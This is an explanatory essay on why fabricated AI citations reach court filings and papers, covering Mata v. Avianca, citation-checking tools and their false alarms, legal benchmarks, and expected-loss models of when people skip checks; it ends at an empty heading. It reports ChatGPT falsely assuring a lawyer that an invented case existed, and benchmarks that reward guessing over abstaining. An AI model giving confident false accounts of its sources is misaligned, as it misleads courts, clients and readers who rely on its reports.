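# Why cheaply verifiable AI errors still reach consequential decisions

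## Which AI errors can be checked in seconds

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes name court decisions, journal articles or software libraries that do not exist. A reference to a case or publication that does not exist as described is called a *fabricated citation*, or hallucinated citation. Most model errors take some knowledge to detect, but a reader can usually catch this one by looking it up, because public registers list nearly all real cases, articles and libraries. Fabricated citations still reach consequential documents. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of invented material in court filings, scientific publications and government policy papers.

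### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out the facts in June 2023, after questioning the plaintiff's two lawyers under oath.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it came after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had little access to federal cases through his firm's database, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had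 read it for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not locate most of the decisions, and named seven. The court ran its own search and could not find all the decisions either. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to hand over copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated.

Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites that display a decision when a user enters its citation, and that he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and "couldn't find it". It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the March brief or only before the April filing. He explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply was that it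 "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing, but in a later declaration he said he asked after the court threatened sanctions in May. Either way, the reply was very weak evidence, because it came from the same process that had produced the case.

Castel imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He sanctioned them for bad faith, and saw nothing wrong with a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. LoDuca had signed the brief without any inquiry, then sworn to the April filing with no basis for doing so. Schwartz had good reason to think that *Varghese* did not exist, avoided confirming it, and kept quiet. Sloppy research alone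 would not have met the bad-faith standard, and Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April.

### Why a model names things that do not exist

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a fragment of text that is likely to follow the text so far. Its training data contain many legal citations, which all share a form consisting of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter (a printed series of decisions), a page, a court and a year. The model learns this form well, but the combination of parties, volume and page is different for every case, and most combinations appear only a few times in the training data. When the model has not retained the right combination, it can still produce text that fits the form, and no step in the writing process checks the result against a list of real cases.

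The fake *Varghese* opinion in *Mata* contains citations that mix real and false details. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, third series, but the real Supreme Court decision called *Zicherman* is in volume 516 of the United States Reports. It also cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* with the right name and volume number, 330, but the wrong reporter. A reference assembled from parts of real publications is a *chimeric reference*. In scholarship, a chimeric reference typically combines a real author with an invented title, though Zhao and colleagues find that the authors are often invented as well.

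Whether a chatbot invents citations also depends on whether the user asks for them. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline to sue, and the response contained no case law. It produced the fake cases when he typed "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". Naser (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. When he gave ten models scholarly topics without asking for references, their 3,030 responses contained no formal citations. When he did ask for references, between 11.4% and 56.8% of them, depending on the model, had no confirmed match in three scholarly databases. Most of the ten models were small or are now old, and the rates are probably a little high, since 8 of 75 rejected references that he rechecked were real.

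Training can make this worse. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that a test which rewards correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. Declining to answer scores nothing for certain, while a guess sometimes scores. The firm's own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions and allows no tools, which rules out web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate, in effect a guessing rate:

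$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so newer models don't always guess less.

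The 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon is a share of the 42% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The firm's published scores imply about 17 per 100 for Opus 5.5. These rates cover factual questions and don't measure citation errors, since a model that guesses at dates won't necessarily make up references.

A chatbot with a search tool first retrieves pages or cases and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can copy a name instead of composing one. That should prevent many fabrications, but not all. The search may return nothing suitable, in which case the model can fall back on likely-looking text, and the model can also misdescribe a case it did retrieve. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues for error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval.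 In the scientific literature, Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise in non-existent references to mid-2024 onwards, and tentatively suggest that AI search and research assistants contributed to it. If they are right, search may have lowered the risk per reference while encouraging people to take far more references from models.

### Existence checks and support checks

An *existence check* means looking up whether a named case, publication, package or function exists and matches its description. A *support check* means reading a real source to see whether it backs the claim that cites it. The existence check is attractive because, as Zhao and colleagues write, "A cited reference exists or it does not."

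A court case can be looked up by its citation. *Varghese* was cited as 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Castel found that this citation belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision that begins on page 1291. Finding a different case there is much stronger evidence of a fake than a search with no results. An unpublished decision would have no page in the Federal Reporter, and a later appeal would not result in another case taking its page, so the lookup rules out Schwartz's possible explanations. The reader also has to check that the case name matches. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at the same citation, and a hurried reader could mistake a working link for confirmation.

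Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier. Entering it on the DOI system's website opens the publisher's page, where the title and authors should match the reference. If there is no DOI, a reader can search for the title in an open index such as Crossref or OpenAlex. A search for the Magesh article, *Hallucination-Free?*, should return a record in volume 22 of the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, starting at page 216. Naser automated this kind of lookup, with a median response time of 1.2 seconds per reference. His scoring, a reasonable guide to what counts as a match in practice, gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and requires 80 to confirm a match. A reference with a real author and a plausible year but an invented title can therefore earn at most 40.

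An *invented package name* is the name of a nonexistent software package that a model recommends. Programmers' tools download packages from public catalogues called registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm, the main one for JavaScript. Typing `npm view` followed by a name prints the package's description and version, or a "404" error if the registry has no such entry. The description also matters because anyone can register an unused name, including someone who has noticed models recommending it.

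A reader can check whether a function exists by looking it up in the documentation. Python's manual page for its `json` module lists `json.loads`, which reads data from text, but no `json.parse`. A model could easily write `json.parse` by mistake because the JavaScript equivalent is `JSON.parse`. The reader can catch this by searching the manual page for the name or by running the line, which stops with an error.

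### Cheap to confirm, easy to notice, likely to be looked for

People who call these errors "easy to catch" tend to confuse three properties: how easy an error is to confirm once somebody suspects it, how easily a reader who suspects nothing will notice it, and how likely readers are to look for it. The last depends on what readers expect and what they stand to lose. Fast lookup mainly makes errors easier to confirm.

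The fabricated case *Varghese* was quick to check but very hard to notice in the brief, where it was one correctly formatted line among others. LoDuca read the brief through without concern. The fabrication was easier to notice in the full text of the supposed opinion, whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish". It opens with a claim over one man's death and turns into the story of another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Even so, LoDuca saw the excerpts before he filed them in April, and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Schwartz said, "I just was not thinking that the case could be fabricated". Avianca's lawyers, however, had every reason to check, because *Varghese*, if real, threatened their defence.

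The fake opinion also attributes a false quotation about the purpose of the Montreal Convention to a real case, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*. *El Al* is a Supreme Court decision and the citation is correct, so it passes an existence check, but the quoted words are not in it. A reader can confirm this quickly by opening the decision and searching for the phrase. Noticing the error takes a specialist, who might recall that the court decided *El Al* in January 1999, four months before the Convention was signed. Readers are also probably less likely to check the quotation than they are to check an invented case, because they would look for the decision first, and finding it would reassure them. Lawyers still file such quotations. UNC Law Library points to one in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, which a federal appeals court discussed in 2026.

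When a cited paper is real but does not support the claim, even confirming the error is no longer quick. Suppose a policy memo cites Naser's audit as evidence that the leading models of late 2026 invent half of their references. The paper exists under that title and author, and a search of its text finds "56.8%". But its list of models includes Claude Haiku 4.5 (the source of the 56.8%) and GPT-5-mini, and none of the leading models of late 2026. To see that the claim fails, a reader has to find the list and know which models lead. In other cases, two competent readers will disagree about whether a paper supports a claim. Zhao and colleagues count only references whose titles do not exist, so their audit leaves out unsupported claims that cite real papers, which may well be common. Of the genuine authorities in Mata's brief, Castel found that one supported the point it was cited for and another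 did so in part.

The errors that a person can check in seconds are therefore false names and, with the source open, false quotations.

### Who is in a position to check

Three parties can check the work. The *submitter*, such as an author, lawyer, developer or consultant, puts their name to it and sends it on. A *gatekeeper*, such as a peer reviewer, editor, opposing lawyer or code reviewer, can review it before it informs a decision or enters the record. The *decision-maker*, such as a judge, official or police force, acts on it.

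In *Mata*, LoDuca, the submitter, did not check the citations in Schwartz's research. Schwartz had looked for the source, found nothing and carried on. Avianca's lawyers, as gatekeepers, exposed the fabricated cases within two weeks, and Judge Castel, as decision-maker, ran his own search before ruling. Few documents get that much scrutiny from people with a reason to doubt them. The UNC Law Library notes that the known court cases are only those in which someone was caught and the court reported it. A fabricated citation that the submitter, gatekeeper and decision-maker all miss looks like any other citation and stays in the record until a later reader tries to find the source.

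## What a check costs and what it can show

Looking up one reference takes seconds, but most papers and briefs contain dozens. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at leading AI and computer security conferences, an average of 39 per paper. At a minute each, an author would need about 40 minutes to check one list by hand. Legal briefs can take far longer. Most of the 323 US federal appeals court briefs downloaded for *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had up to 200 citations, and the longest had more than 1,000.

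### Machine time and human time

With software, checking a document costs almost nothing. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the cost of one conference-wide scan at about $0.04 per paper. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each entry in several bibliographic databases and runs a web search for those it cannot resolve. At that price, scanning all the papers in *GhostCite* would cost about $2,300.

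Xu and colleagues used their own program, which compared only titles, and it flagged 2,530 references because the closest title it could find was less than 90% similar. Sixteen trained research assistants then spent about a month working out which of these were fake, checking each one at least twice. If they had worked full time, that would be about an hour per reference, though the real figure is probably lower. Of the flagged references, 1,301 were real publications and 490 were websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources. The other 739 were invalid. The team could not trace 603 of these at all, and the remaining 136 were real works with wrong details.

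A *false alarm* is a flag that marks a genuine source as fabricated. About seven in ten of these flags were false alarms, counting the websites and repositories. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, also found that most suspicious references were not hallucinated.

The human work takes so long because one successful search proves that a paper exists, but ruling a paper out takes more than a single failed search. Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science index, returned nothing for one flagged reference, "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", but the paper exists under a much longer title. Another reference placed a paper called "Heimdallr" at a 2021 systems conference, and the team went through the complete proceedings before calling it untraceable.

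So the four-cent check produces only a list of suspect citations, and someone still has to investigate them. When GPTZero, a company with its own citation checker, scanned papers from the NeurIPS conference, it had an employee verify every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026).

A program may also accept invalid references. Xu and colleagues sampled 400 accepted references and found no invalid ones. That result is still compatible with up to about 0.75% of accepted references being invalid, which would be some 16,000 in their collection.

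### How often the checkers are wrong

Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote store a fabricated reference like any other, as *CheckIfExist* (2026) points out, but dedicated checkers look references up. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of these checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong venue to complete invention.

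| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the real references. On a list of 39 references with one fake, a checker with those rates would probably flag the fake and about 19 real ones. An editor who got reports like that for every submission would soon stop reading them.

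The test is small, and false alarm rates vary widely. The program in *GhostCite* flagged only about 1 reference in 870. The rates probably differ partly because the programs count different things as problems. A checker that compares authors, venues and identifiers as well as titles will flag a real paper if the reference gives the preprint instead of the published version, but it will also catch some errors that a title check misses.

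An author without a dedicated tool can ask a chatbot to check references. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025, with web search switched on, on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The average model judged 38 of the 100 correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) reports much better results from October 2026, using prompts that tell the chatbot to look up each reference. In a list of 100 references, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 invented ones and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title resembled a real paper's. They detected only some of another 10 references with corrupted details. The pilot doesn't report how many of the 80 genuine references were wrongly flagged, so the amount of follow-up work is unknown.

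A chatbot may also give a verdict without looking anything up. According to The Decoder, the developers of CiteAudit, a free checker, found that proprietary models don't run traceable searches even when told to.

### The 17% rate that fell to 0.14%

False alarms can also mislead researchers who measure how common fabricated citations are. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no publication. A reader then asked how that figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors. İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). He had re-examined the same 50 papers and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, a rate of 0.14%.

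The first audit took its references from PDF files. Text extraction from a PDF often loses spaces, so a DOI can run into whatever follows it. İlter's program accepted letters, colons and slashes after a valid DOI, so it included the web address printed next to it. When the whole string failed to resolve, the program recorded the DOI as invented. Of the 154 citations it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had lost their endings. Titles without spaces failed to match any record, and the program treated fragments of tables and captions as references, which no database contained.

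The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones. Of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged as phantoms, 731 matched a reference in the papers' source files, and İlter found no fabrication among them. The other 208 were probably fragments. The first audit therefore overstated the rate more than a hundredfold and missed every actual fabrication.

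For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files. He also stopped treating an unanswered query as evidence that a work didn't exist. He still had to judge 326 references himself, with help from Claude but no second person to check him. Four remain unresolved, and if all four were fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%.

Other audits that read PDFs can make the same errors. Zhao and colleagues partly guard against them by subtracting the share of references that went unmatched before chatbots existed. This removes the effect of extraction errors as long as their rate stays constant from year to year.

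### A chimeric reference in a checker

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were chimeric references. One is a distorted citation of *Self-Refine*, a real 2023 paper by Aman Madaan and colleagues. It gives the paper's correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists invented authors.

A checker that only resolves identifiers will open the page for *Self-Refine* and pass the reference. İlter's checker also scores the similarity between the cited title and the registered one from 0 to 100, and counts 85 or more as verified. None of the 13 fabrications passed as verified, so the extra words must have pulled this title below 85. The checker then searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title, and should find the real paper again with a similar score. Scores between 50 and 85 are labelled "partial match". İlter's run produced 277 partial matches, and only eight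 were fabricated. Most of the others were real works with slightly different titles, or blog posts and reports, so a hurried reader would have good reason to accept this one.

Comparing authors would expose this reference, since the real record names Madaan. But İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. For five, the altered title no longer led to the real work, so the program had no authors to compare. The other two passed as real papers with a variant title because their author lists matched. The comparison checks whether the cited list includes the surnames of the first three real authors, so a reference that adds invented authors to the real ones can pass. Naser's scoring has a similar gap, because an exact title and the right year confirm a match even if every author is wrong.

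Searching by hand can also mislead. Google Scholar creates a stub record for a reference it cannot match to a document, as the librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Once a published paper has cited a fake reference, a search for it may therefore return a result. A careful reader has to open the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it.

### Checking a legal brief

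A legal citation has more parts than a scholarly reference, and some parts are harder to check than others. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real court filings into five types and built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to see which of them AI can detect. The team took 1,000 of its 1,300 short excerpts from appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in use, and inserted errors into many of them. The other 300 pair a real case with a language model's account of what the court decided, which the team verified on Westlaw.

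The models worked as agents that could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as searching the web, searching the text of an opinion, or looking up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table gives recall, the share of errors that a model found. A pincite is the page number that a lawyer gives for a particular quotation or point.

| Type of error | What finding it takes | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
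|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Looking up the citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | Looking it up and comparing names | 100% | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | A copy with the official page numbers | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | Searching the opinion for the words | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | Reading the opinion | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations come from an easy test, because the team made these citations by combining random numbers with the names of reporters that don't exist. The citation for *Varghese*, the invented case in *Mata*, had a real reporter and a plausible page. The team also left alone any citation that CourtListener could not find, so the benchmark contains no invented citations to decisions that only a commercial database would hold, which are the fakes that a free lookup reveals least about.

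Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the team's post on a Princeton blog, gave earlier figures of 82.8% overall and only 18.2% for pincites. GPT-5's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

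GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%. For every 100 errors in the text, it found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. The best F1 score was 68.8%, from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which found 63 of every 100 errors and raised about 20 false alarms. A court could choose between these depending on whether it would rather miss errors or check false alarms. The excerpts contain many more errors than an ordinary brief, so in practice false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better.

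GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the median excerpt had two citations. It hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, partly because it often repeated a lookup that had already failed. At that rate, a brief with 200 citations would need something like a thousand steps. That is feasible for a machine, but it is far more work than the single lookup people have in mind when they call the check trivial.

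The agents also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made before chatbots existed. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter instead of volume 276. A failed lookup can therefore come from a typing error in a genuine citation, which is another reason for a person to check the citation before accusing anyone.

### Paywalls and missing page numbers

Liu and colleagues' test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that had no result on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code 10.9%. Many of these citations use numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assigns to decisions not published in a printed reporter. In the full set of briefs, about one genuine citation in ten had no result on CourtListener, so many real cases will look fake to anyone who relies on that lookup alone.

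GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it tried other sources. When CourtListener had no record of *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with a Westlaw number, GPT-5 found another federal court document that cited the case and accepted it on that basis. The answer was right, but the method is risky because a fake case already cited in one filing would pass the same test. Tay describes the same problem in scholarship.

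Looking further costs money. PACER, the US federal courts' own records system, charges by the page, and commercial databases bill up to $100 per query. Free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers because these come from commercial publishers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, which largely explains the low scores on pincites.

A lawyer whose firm subscribes to Westlaw barely notices these costs. They fall mainly on litigants without a lawyer, whom Liu and colleagues describe as the group most likely to draft with a chatbot and least likely to have a subscription. Paywalls are a weaker excuse for a citation like *Varghese*, which a free lookup is enough to expose. Paywalls matter more when models cite obscure decisions, and Liu and colleagues find that newer models do this more often.

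The effort and expense of checking a case depend on policy. In Canada, the non-profit database CanLII gives free access to judgments from all courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But when Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post, CanLII did not allow automated agents. Under that policy, a court could not use the database to scan every filing automatically.

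In scholarship, paywalls mostly affect the support check, because titles, authors and identifiers are open to anyone but the papers themselves often aren't. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that downloads cited papers and uses a language model to compare them with the claims they are cited for. For a typical paper with 50 references, it can get the full text of about 30. Checking those takes roughly 800 calls to the model and up to half an hour on one consumer graphics card. To check the other 20, someone needs a subscription or a library.

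### Fewer invented sources, more wrong ones

The existence check would matter less if newer models stopped inventing sources. Liu and colleagues tested whether they had, giving eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT the same 100 or so legal drafting tasks and checking over 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the improvement then stopped. GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%, significantly worse than the best GPT-4o release. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites this test as evidence that the problem isn't diminishing with newer models. However, the test ends with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

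More recent tests suggest that the answer depends on the material and on whether the model searches. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes, and the best almost never invented a citation. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented no citations or almost none. Some small models rarely or never used the tool, and the worst of these invented 23.8% of the sections it cited. American case law is much harder to cite from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search. On tasks that required recalling cases, 20 of the models gave wrong or largely wrong authorities more than 94% of the time. Part of the gap is probably because a country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, and other texts repeat the statutes more often.

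Models that rarely invent legal provisions can still cite real ones that don't support their claims. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations to legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% named a provision that doesn't exist, but 45.2% named a real one that didn't support the claim. Checking only whether each provision exists would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations. The best model in that test, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right, so the failures are concentrated in weaker models. Still, a user who looks up every provision and finds that they all exist may trust the answer too much.

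### Who can check cheaply

The existence check is easiest for the submitter. An author who looks up each reference while adding it never faces a list of 39 at once, and has the source file that İlter needed for a reliable audit. False alarms are also easy for the author to resolve, because people usually remember where they found a real paper. If nothing turns up, the author can delete the reference without proving that it is fake.

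A reviewer or editor usually receives a PDF and has none of this background. Before accusing anyone, they have to rule out a misprint, a changed title, a gap in the database and a source behind a paywall, the same work that took sixteen people a month. A judge can make the lawyer do this work by ordering them to produce the decision, as Castel did in *Mata*. A journal could do the same by asking the author for a copy of the cited source.

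Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for takes everybody a lot of work, though it takes the least for a submitter who has read the source. Checking that the cited sources exist takes well under an hour per document for a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription, or a researcher whose references mostly have DOIs. That is a small part of the time it takes to write a brief or a paper, so the time required alone cannot explain why they skip this check.

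## When skipping the check pays

An hour of checking is little compared with the time it takes to write a brief, but a submitter may compare it with the loss they expect from skipping it. Someone who cares only about that loss will check when

$$C < q \times d \times L$$

Here C is the cost of the check, q is the chance that the document contains at least one fabricated citation, and d is the chance that somebody catches it and punishes the submitter. L is the submitter's loss if punished, including any fine, lost clients and damage to their reputation. The economist Gary Becker modelled crime in the same way. As FindLaw summarises his model, a person commits an offence if the expected utility is positive, so more likely or heavier punishment can deter it.

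If each of n citations has the same independent chance p of being a fabrication, then

$$q = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a lawyer has a brief with 30 citations, needs two minutes to look up each one, and values an hour at $300. Checking them all takes an hour, so the cost of checking, C, is $300. The chance that a fabrication leads to punishment, d, is 5%.

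| Error rate per citation (p) | Chance of at least one fabrication (q) | Checking pays if the loss (L) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | about $6,300 |
| 1% | 26% | about $23,000 |
| 0.1% | 3% | about $203,000 |

The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* would not justify the check at any of these rates, though the harm to the lawyers' reputations probably cost them more than the fine.

The 5% is a guess, because nobody can count uncaught fabrications. The true figure varies from case to case and is much higher when the other side has a reason to look. If d is 50%, the threshold at a 1% error rate falls to about $2,300. Errors also tend to cluster, since a model with little information about an obscure area of law may invent several cases in one brief and none in the next. For a given p, clustering lowers the chance that a brief contains a fabrication, but a brief with six fakes is easier to catch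 than one with a single fake.

The formula fits the first filing in *Mata* better than the second. By April, both the other side and the judge had questioned the cases, so q and d were close to 100%, and looking up the seven disputed cases would have cost about $70 at the rate above. LoDuca filed anyway, but if, as he testified, he never suspected that any were fake, his own estimate of q was near zero. Submitters act on their own estimate of q, which can be far from the true value.

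### Why better models can mean fewer checks

When fabrications are rare, q is roughly n times p, so a tenfold fall in the error rate raises the threshold almost tenfold. Suppose the lawyer in the example would lose $50,000 if caught. At a 1% error rate, skipping the check has an expected loss of about $650, so the lawyer pays $300 to check, and if the check is perfect, no fabrication reaches the court. With a better model that has a 0.1% error rate, the expected loss is $74, so the lawyer skips the check, and about 3% of briefs reach the court with a fabrication, up from none. For a lawyer who never checked anyway, the same improvement cuts the share of affected briefs from 26% to 3%. The overall effect therefore depends on how many people were checking before.

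Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a milder result by treating a check as a search that may stop before it finds the error. In this model, checking stops paying once the chance of an error in a draft falls below

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the time an undetected error costs later, and R is the time needed to repair one. With values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, a worker who knows the error rate checks just long enough to let errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the model is. A better model saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the worker stops checking. Lijo's c includes costs that other people pay. A submitter who ignores those has a smaller c and gives up checking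 sooner.

Hardly anyone knows the error rate, though. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer has no evidence about where a given tool tends to fail on a given task, and so must either verify everything or accept significant risk. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of a tool's citations are fabricated, a lawyer would have to check about 3,000 citations and find no fakes, by the statistical rule that Lijo uses. That is 100 briefs of the size in the example, or 100 hours of lookups, and a new version of the model could make the result obsolete.

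Most users will guess the error rate instead, and guessing too low can lose more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the model is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts containing figures from company filings. In one set, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer checked every draft and missed no wrong figures. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. The prompt also stated what lookups and errors cost, in amounts that made a full check worthwhile only above 4.5%, so the reviewer was largely doing the arithmetic it had been given. The test is relevant to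 automated pipelines but isn't evidence of how people behave.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically.

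Employers face the same problem when they pay for vigilance. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The example above shows why, since an employer who pays a reviewer only for catching a fabrication must offer at least C divided by q, which is about $1,150 per brief caught at a 1% error rate and about $10,100 at 0.1%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2020 in which an organisation may do best to hold back investment in AI reliability so that its staff keep gathering information themselves.

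### Costs that fall on other people

L counts only what the submitter loses, but a fabricated citation also wastes the time of opponents, judges and readers. Suppose each brief containing one takes up five hours of their time in total, worth $1,500 at the lawyer's rate. At a 1% error rate, a $300 check saves these other people $390 on average, so it is worth making even before counting the submitter's own risk. The submitter will still skip it unless their own loss would exceed $23,000. At 0.1%, the check saves other people only $44, and skipping it would be reasonable if those five hours were the only harm. A wrong ruling or a wasted research project would do far more harm than that. *AI Debt* compares unvalidated AI output to a loan that someone other than the borrower often repays.

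The volume of work matters as well as the error rate. Liu and colleagues find that the burden on courts is growing through both more filings and more citations per filing. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

Readers have to ration their attention. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a reader who can ignore, check or trust a paper and who knows each author's reputation, meaning the probability that the author's paper is correct. Using a correct paper is worth V, using an incorrect one does damage D, and checking takes effort c. The reader checks authors whose reputation lies between c/V and 1 − c/D, ignores those below and trusts those above. If V is 1, D is 2 and c is 0.2, the reader checks authors with reputations between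 20% and 90%. If c rises to 0.5, the range narrows to between 50% and 75%, and at two thirds it disappears.

As writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same attention. Readers have less time to spare for each check, so they stop reading unknown authors and stop checking established ones. A fabricated reference would therefore be safest from detection in a paper by an established author. In the same model, readers check a wider range of authors if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing. For Kuhle, a check means going through proofs, data and code, which is still slow. Checking that a reference exists now takes much less effort, so on this model readers should be doing it more often.

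### When the check costs four cents

Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of the scan at about $0.04 per paper, which we can use to test the expected-loss formula. With C at $0.04, a 5% chance of punishment and 30 references, scanning pays if the author would lose more than about $3 if punished at a 1% error rate, or $27 at 0.1%. Almost every author stands to lose more than that, so if expected loss were the whole explanation, nearly everyone who uses AI to find references would scan them.

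False alarms raise the cost of a check. With a noisy checker, an author might have to look up 15 genuine references by hand, which adds $150 in the example. But the program that Xu and colleagues used flags so few references that it would nearly always flag none in a list of 30. Legal citations are harder to scan, and many authors have probably never heard of these programs. Still, price can't explain why an author who could run a check for a few cents doesn't, so something else must keep people from considering it at all.

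### Experiments that change the cost of checking

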